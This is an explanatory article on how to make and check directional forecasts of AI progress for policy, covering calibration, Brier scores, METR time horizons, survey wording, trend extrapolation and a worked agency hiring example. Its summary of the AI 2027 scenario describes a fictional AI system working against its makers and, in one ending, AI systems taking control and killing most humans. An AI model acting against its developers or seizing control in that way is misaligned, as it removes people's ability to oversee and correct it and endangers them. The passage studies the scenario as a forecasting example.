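# Making and updating directional forecasts of AI's trajectory for policy purposes

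## What a directional forecast is

People who make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have to guess where the technology is going. A power line takes years to build, a law can take as long to pass, and a regulator that wants staff who can test new AI models has to start hiring before those models exist. A small field of AI forecasters tries to help by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, extending trend lines and writing stories about the future. Much of their attention goes to predicting the year when AI will match people at most intellectual work, a point they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call a forecast of when AI will reach AGI a timeline.

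A directional forecast is a claim about whether a named quantity will rise or fall over a stated period, whether it will change faster or slower than a baseline, or which of two events will happen first. A baseline is a simple expectation, such as "the past trend continues". The phrase "directional forecast" describes a practice and is not an established technical term, though analysts do speak loosely of the "directional signal" in a set of forecasts.

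### Sign, relative speed and order

The simplest directional forecast gives only the direction of change, such as that developers will use more computing power to train their largest models in 2028 than they did in 2026. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026 by the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that this training compute has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Most readers would already expect the increase given that history, so the forecast adds little.

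A claim about relative speed adds more information because it compares the change with a baseline. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a recent speed-up. A forecaster could therefore claim that the horizon will double more often than every seven months through 2028. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

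The best-known claim about the order of events concerns economic growth. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow "takeoff" as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he argued that takeoff would probably be slow. At 3% annual growth, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's claim includes no date, but it matters to governments because it implies several years of visibly abnormal growth before growth becomes explosive.

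### How a point prediction differs

A point prediction gives a single value or date, which leaves out how widely the forecaster's probabilities are spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has published a full probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, analyzes the 2026 version. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

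Summarizing this as "2028" would name a year that Kokotajlo himself expected to pass without the event. "2030" is better, but most listeners would take it to mean "between 2029 and 2031". Forethought also split the distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The first two figures can be combined into a claim about order, that such AI will arrive before the next presidential term ends in January 2033. That claim has a probability of 63%, compared with 35% for the most likely single term.

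### How a scenario differs: *AI 2027*

A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could unfold. The most widely discussed example in this field is Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, they make OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's best system, and in March a successor outperforms the best human programmers. Over the rest of the year, AI-run research produces systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task. Then a leaked memo reveals signs that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

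The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, AI systems gradually come to run everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company moves to a safer design and humans keep control. The authors thought the race ending was more plausible and wrote it first. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

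The year in the title *AI 2027* was the mode of its authors' forecasts, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians were later, though many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the date stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four outcomes in five. The pace of events within 2027 was close to the authors' median guess, though they thought it could plausibly run five times slower or faster.

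Ignoring this distinction has caused confusion. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists newspapers that compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one, which made the revision look bigger than it was.

A story of this kind also runs fast because of the method used to write it. The authors worked forward one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay in a series of individual staff views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the result to a building schedule that allows for no mishaps. Wars, crashes and sudden regulation are each unlikely in a given month, so the most plausible next step never includes them, and such shocks can delay AI more than lucky breaks can speed it up. The essay still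 rates the story as more likely than any other single story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland, another of the authors, illustrated the problem by imagining a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave such an event out every time, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

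### What detail costs

Each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Even if each step had a 90% chance, the whole story would have only about a 35% chance.

The steps in a real scenario are seldom independent. If AI learns to write software better than any human, faster AI research also becomes more likely, and links like that make the whole scenario more likely. But the whole can never be more likely than its least likely step. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that *AI 2027* assigns to its AI, so by his estimate the complete scenario can be no more likely than that.

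A directional claim is more probable than any single scenario in which it comes true, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such scenarios. "AI will speed up AI research before it takes over most office work" comes true in *AI 2027* and in many other scenarios, including slow and peaceful ones. Scenarios are still worth writing, because their writers learn things by filling in the gaps that they would not learn by estimating a growth rate. The *AI 2027* team, for example, tried for some time to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to make AI safe, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. This tells us something about how hard the problem is, but it does not make the story more probable.

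### Calibration and the Brier score

Directional forecasts still need probabilities, which can be checked in standard ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives 80% to a hundred claims is well calibrated at that level if about eighty come true.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns a set of forecasts into one number. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts:

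Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast that gives no information.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for giving the probability they actually believe. Suppose ten forecasts at 80% produce eight hits and two misses. The average squared gap is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Forecasting 100% each time would have scored a worse 0.20, as would forecasting 60%. Calibration alone is a weaker test, because someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, even though those answers don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

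Neither measure works yet for AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Claims about the direction of compute or of time horizons can be checked within months, and a forecaster who makes them regularly builds up a record that others can inspect. It is uncertain how well that record predicts accuracy about AGI, since someone can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions but not on vague, long-term ones.

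### Which signals hold up

The RAND review makes the most direct attempt to separate directional evidence from other evidence. It rates six kinds of signal about AI timelines by how robust they are.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in training compute | High | Compute is necessary for new abilities but does not guarantee them |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational, and bubbles occur |
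| Shift of AGI forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the pools of forecasters are biased |
| Continuation of scaling laws (the regular gains in performance from more compute and data) | Medium | The pattern may break if methods or measures change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

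One large survey of AI researchers shows why direction and date are at opposite ends of the table. Between its 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Both moved earlier, but the 2023 dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions sound nearly alike, and it would be hard to plan around either date.

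According to a note under the table, the ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". A signal can be consistent and still wrong, as when investment keeps rising until a bubble bursts. The third row's independence is also open to doubt. Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. When surveys, markets and models all move toward earlier dates, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected and had reached the same view separately.

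Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text of RAND's review, while human researchers set the direction, checked the facts and revised. The reviewers caught wrong or non-existent citations and overconfident claims in the drafts, and they checked every reference again at the end. The ratings are best taken as a careful team's judgement of a literature, since they aren't based on a measured record of which signals turned out to be right.

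### Too vague to be wrong

The main objection to directional forecasts is that a bare direction is too easy to get right. *AI 2027* calls claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and aims to be concrete so that people can judge years later who was right. Lifland said on AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely.

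A directional forecast that gives no rate or date is hard to test and hard to plan around. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field. Simon said that the abilities of thinking machines would "increase rapidly until in a visible future" they covered the same range of problems as the human mind. He also said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The chess prediction failed publicly in 1967, and people could learn from the failure. (A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.) Nothing that happened in the lean decades after 1957 could have refuted the first claim, because "rapidly" had no rate attached and "visible" had no date. That claim looks rather good today, but it would not have helped an official drawing up a budget in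 1960.

The objection is strongest against claims about sign, especially when the quantity has been rising for years. It is weaker against claims about relative speed, because a stated baseline makes them possible to refute. Claims about order can be testable and still fail a policymaker, because the test may come too late. If output doubled in one year with no four-year doubling before it, Christiano's claim would be refuted, but by then a government would already have needed to know that it was wrong.

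Some decisions need more precise forecasts than others. Sarma and colleagues regard the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence", since either date calls for preparation now. That is reasonable advice on whether to begin, but it is less useful to an agency that needs three years to recruit and train a team of model testers, because the difference determines whether the team will be ready in time. The agency can't decide when to hire from a forecast that progress will be "faster than expected", but it might be able to from a forecast that AI agents will handle month-long software projects before the first recruits finish training.

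## Writing a thesis that evidence can contradict

"AI agents will handle month-long software projects before the first recruits finish training" is a more useful forecast than "progress will be faster than expected", but people could still argue over whether it had come true, because it includes no criteria for which projects count or how many the agents have to finish. Public statements about AI are often looser still. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quoted Amodei as expecting the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Two people could look at the same system a year later and disagree about whether it was scary.

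A forecaster can make a claim testable by taking these steps in order:

1. Name the quantity, and who measures it.
2. Say whether it concerns what AI can do, how widely people use it, or its effects on society.
3. State the direction of change and the baseline.
4. Set the start and end dates.
5. Attach a probability.
6. Write down what would count against the claim, including results that would weaken it before the end date.

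The first step is harder than it looks because a quantity that is easy to count can still be uninformative. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the prediction had not come true and that the share of code was a poor measure. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet Anthropic employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

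Other quantities sound precise but are hard to measure. One example, from Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, is the share of labour that AI has automated. If a restaurant owner designs a new menu that machines can cook instead of automating the old kitchen, it is unclear how much of the old labour the machines have replaced. Even "leading lab" needs a definition. Sempere's forecasting group counted any lab that had, within the past two years, trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time.

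### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often conflate. A capability exists once a single AI system has it, even if that system is only available inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or everyday work. Effects on society begin when AI measurably changes things like productivity, employment or national security.

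The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, so the old gaps may not be a good guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

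Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. Officials trying to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons need forecasts of capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Officials planning job retraining can wait longer and watch the labour market. In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

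### How definitions move the answer

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which they called the full automation of labour. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

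This result is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The respondents who answered about all occupations had first considered particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought physical work to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers *would* replace all workers, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment.

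The way a survey asks for probabilities also affects the answers. In one survey, half the respondents estimated the years by which an event would reach set probabilities, such as 50%, and the other half estimated the probability of the event by set years. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

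A tighter definition can remove some of the ambiguity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from a US database of occupations, so respondents knew which tasks counted and whom the machines had to outperform. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. That is 17 years earlier than 2047, but the definition explains only part of the gap, because the respondents were different people answering more than a year later.

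### A worked example

Suppose an agency is deciding in December 2026 whether to start recruiting model testers, who would not be ready until the end of 2029. Its starting thesis is "AI agents will take over longer software work". The table turns this into four claims. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a model.

| Claim | Source of data | Resolves as true if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
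| **Capability on tests:** the time horizon at 80% success will double more often than every seven months in 2027 and 2028 | METR's measurements of publicly released models | The best model released by the end of 2028 has a horizon more than 10.8 times that of the best model released by the end of 2026 | 85% |
| **Capability on ordinary projects:** an AI agent will complete most month-long projects by the end of 2029 | Twenty unpublished projects, each of which took a skilled engineer about a month | Reviewers who don't know who did the work accept at least 11 of the 20 from one system | 90% |
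| **Deployment:** more firms will give agents long tasks | A new question in a government business survey | The share of firms with software developers that gave an agent a week-long task in the past month rises by at least 20 percentage points from early 2027 to late 2029 | 75% |
| **Effect on society:** employment of software developers will grow more slowly than professional employment overall | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, annual averages by occupation | The percentage change from 2026 to 2029 is lower for developers than for all professional occupations | 60% |

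The figure of 10.8 comes from the baseline, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. Two years contain 24/7, or about 3.4, doublings, and 2^(24/7) is about 10.8. The baseline is METR's long-run trend at 50% success, but the claim uses 80% because METR's tests are nearly too easy to measure the best models at 50%. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low, but METR's interval was wide enough to contain the forecast's whole range from 15 to 40 hours.

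The 80% measure also has problems. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the best public models score a little over an hour on it, and warned that the score increasingly depends on niche tasks. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for handling any change in METR's tasks, such as linking the old and new figures through models that METR has tested on both sets.

A forecast of a test score is harder to check when the test's questions change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked experts to predict the best score on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and their median forecast was 33%. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But that score was on the questions for one quarter of 2025, and a later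 score on other questions could be lower.

The thesis includes a claim about ordinary projects because time horizon may not measure what the agency wants to know. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon, if any, would show that AI could replace human coders. The choice of projects matters as much as their length. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of the year on fairly difficult software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. If the agency chose only tasks like these, its claim might already be true when it was written. The agency should include projects where people have to judge the quality of the design, and settle the list before seeing any results.

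The best-known milestone for this kind of work is the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders can't observe which option it would prefer. A claim about the results of a survey of firms is easier to settle. But if more than 80% of firms already use agents this way in early 2027, the claim should be void, because a rise of 20 points would be impossible.

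The employment claim could fail even if the others come true. Cheaper software might increase demand enough that firms hire more developers even as they use more agents. Comparing developers with other professionals removes some of the effect of a recession, but slower growth in developer employment would still not prove that AI caused it.

The agency can now say what would count against its thesis. If the 80% horizon grows less than 3.3-fold during 2027, progress will be behind the baseline of doubling every seven months after one year. If agents improve on METR's tests but reviewers keep rejecting their work on ordinary projects, the broad thesis is in doubt, because the tests only stand in for that work. The agency should write this down now, because by 2029 someone will want to explain the rejections away.

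Careful drafting won't prevent every dispute. Cotra also predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), which reviews the January predictions, says that even this one turned out to be more ambiguous than expected.

### Two ways to break up a broad thesis

A forecaster can choose four claims by hand for a narrow topic, but a broader one, such as how the technology rivalry between the United States and China will develop, requires a method for finding the right short-run questions. The forecaster can start with possible futures and look for trends that would lead to them, or start with a belief they hold and work out what would change it.

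In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) set out the first approach for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They began with three scenarios for 2025, which combined rising or falling US–China tensions with a booming or declining AI industry. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors and found measurable quantities for each. For tensions, these were trade, visas, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could then predict these quantities' future values on a platform called Foretell.

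What interested CSET was how far the crowd's forecast departed from the past trend:

Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Dividing each departure from the projection by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic quantities on the same scale. The crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was about 0.9 intervals toward greater tension. The overall score for tensions depended on how the four measures were weighted. It was 0.6 with equal weights, and 0.8 with half the weight on trade and a tenth on the airspace incursions. The first results pointed toward the two scenarios with rising tensions and, of those two, only mildly favoured the one in which the AI industry also boomed.

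CSET later checked the crowd's forecasts on 16 quantities whose values had become known. The crowd's average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for a simple projection of the trend. The crowd beat the projection on nine quantities, lost on two and roughly tied on five. One of the 16 was the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, which rose sharply during the pandemic and which the crowd predicted almost perfectly. Without it, the average errors are about 0.28 and 0.47. The sample is small, and some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so some forecasters may have seen part of the answer. The check also tested only whether the crowd could predict the individual quantities, and not whether those quantities were good guides to the scenarios.

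CSET then used forecasts to look for the source of a disagreement. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers about relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, and split them into those who expected improvement and those who did not. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measures: public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of their defence contracts. On all three, the crowd of nearly 400 forecasters was closer to the group that did not expect improvement. Comparing the forecasts gave the experts something specific to argue about, which is probably the method's most practical use for a divided government committee.

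The second approach uses what the Forecasting Research Institute calls conditional trees. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested it in *Conditional Trees* (2024) on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially.

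A question-writing team that included the interviewers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact rules. One broad worry was that AI would take away people's power through administration. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds. The writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases in which the rules would give the wrong answer.

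Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The researchers combined the two estimates into a "value of information". A simple version is how far a forecaster expects their probability to move, on average. Suppose someone gives an outcome a 10% chance, and would move to 30% if a warning sign appeared and to 5% if it did not. If the sign has a 20% chance of appearing, the expected movement is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A sign that would move them to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, gives an expected movement of about 1.6 points.

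The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. But the best of all the new questions would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, by their own estimates. Those estimates came from eight people making very quick judgements about remote events, and nobody knows yet whether they will change their minds as they said they would. The method is also resource-intensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

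The agency could use a simpler version by asking the officials who control the hiring budget how each of the four software claims would change their decision. If a doubling of METR's time horizon wouldn't change it, the agency should spend its money on testing ordinary projects instead.

### Repairing Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use any interface that people use for digital work. The document it had sent to the White House made a weaker claim, that such systems *could* emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). Neither version gives a probability, but the first wording suggests one above 50%, while the second is compatible with perhaps 25%.

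Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable by listing three things such an AI could automate: all or virtually all AI research and development, most remote scientific research within a given company or lab, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could not do *any* of the three by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant the prediction had about a 50% chance of coming true, and put his own probability at about 6%.

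This is much better than the original, but if AI could automate AI research and not most office work, Anthropic's prediction would still be neither clearly true nor clearly false under this rule. Greenblatt treats the automation of AI research as the minimum, and a tighter version would make that the only test. Outsiders might still struggle to judge whether it had been met, since a company could keep its best system private.

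Greenblatt also worked backward from March 2027 to determine what would happen earlier if Anthropic was right. By June 2026, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast and usually complete tasks that take them two weeks. The speed-up would be fivefold by September, and by December AI would do virtually all research engineering. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. These milestones are probably the most useful part of the repair. Well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail half the time, so the result in July 2027 will be weak evidence by itself, but the two paths were far enough apart for evidence to start distinguishing them a year earlier.

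In December 2026 the prediction is still unresolved, but the evidence has shifted in Anthropic's favor. In April Redwood Research published Greenblatt's updated probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from around 15% to a little under 30%. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

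That number measures the speed of AI progress as a whole, while Greenblatt's milestones measure the speed of engineers, so the two aren't directly comparable. However, he guessed in 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If that is even roughly right, AI is helping Anthropic far more than he expected, and at least as much as his reconstruction of Anthropic's view required for September. But AI may also be helping with parts of research other than engineering, in which case the engineers' own speed-up could be smaller.

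Anthropic's dates still look early. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI requires more than that, and his deadline is less than seven months away.

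## Extending measured trends

The agency's first claim used a baseline in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. To find a baseline like that, a forecaster plots a series of measurements on a scale that turns steady progress into a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time, and extending the line gives a projection, to which the forecaster adds a range. The arithmetic is easy, but the choice of data and scale can change the answer a great deal.

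### From a series to a projection

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every month, its value after t months is

value(t) = starting value × 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. The logarithm of such a quantity rises in a straight line, so forecasters usually plot the logarithm against the date and fit a line to it. If the natural logarithm rises by g a month, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. A series whose logarithm rises by 0.1 a month doubles about every seven months.

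If the time horizon is 3 hours today, a seven-month doubling time brings it to 3 × 2^(12/7), or about 10 hours, after a year. A four-month doubling time brings it to 3 × 2^(12/4), or 24 hours. The direction is the same, but the second figure is 2.4 times the first. After two years the projections are 32 and 192 hours, a sixfold difference. A planner could conclude from either trend that agents will handle a full day's work within a year, but only from the four-month trend that they will handle a month's work within two years.

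Over long periods, an error in the starting value matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the horizon is really 1.5 hours rather than 3, every projection halves, and the forecast predicts each horizon length one doubling time too early. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecaster looks, so a range that covers only the uncertainty in today's measurement will be too narrow.

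The forecaster also has to decide which models count as data points. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests four ways to choose them. The usual way is to include only models that set a new record. Another is to track the best available score day by day and draw straight lines between records, which stops a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. The paper's main conclusions were the same with all four.

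### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't pass 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Converting them to log-odds straightens this curve:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly, and a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The forecaster extends a straight line through the log-odds and converts the result back to a score with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

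On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, which is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, named two mistakes in his own forecasts. One was not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% was a doubling and not a minor gain of two points.

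Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In log-odds, his two forecasts imply a gain of about 1.1 a year between 2026 and 2030. The actual gain was about 3.2 in nine months, roughly four times as fast. If he had plotted the scores in log-odds, he would have seen that the small early gains were already part of a steep line, though not how steep it was going to be.

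Log-odds need an adjustment when guessing earns points or when faulty questions make 100% impossible. Guessing on a test with four options per question earns about 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Epoch AI corrected one of its series by subtracting the guessing rate from each score and dividing the result by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate.

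### METR's time horizon

A measure based on human working time has no fixed ceiling, which is one reason METR's time horizon became so popular with forecasters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. According to a review of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours would average to two. For tasks without a measured time, it used an estimate.

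AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR describes the next step in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: it fits a logistic curve for each AI agent that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes a human. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%, which is h × 0.25^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Neither figure is the time that the AI spends working, since a model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

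GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every seven months, but the rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the trend again using 228 tasks, up from 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
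|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for the oldest models) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

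METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The new tasks include much longer ones, and most of the times people need to complete them are estimates.

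Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, and sources disagree about them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Todd puts the 80% horizon at three hours in April, but Redwood Research estimated a little over an hour for the best public models.

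Disagreements about the level of the trend matter less for a directional forecast than they seem to. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the human times to reflect failed attempts, small samples and guesswork. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

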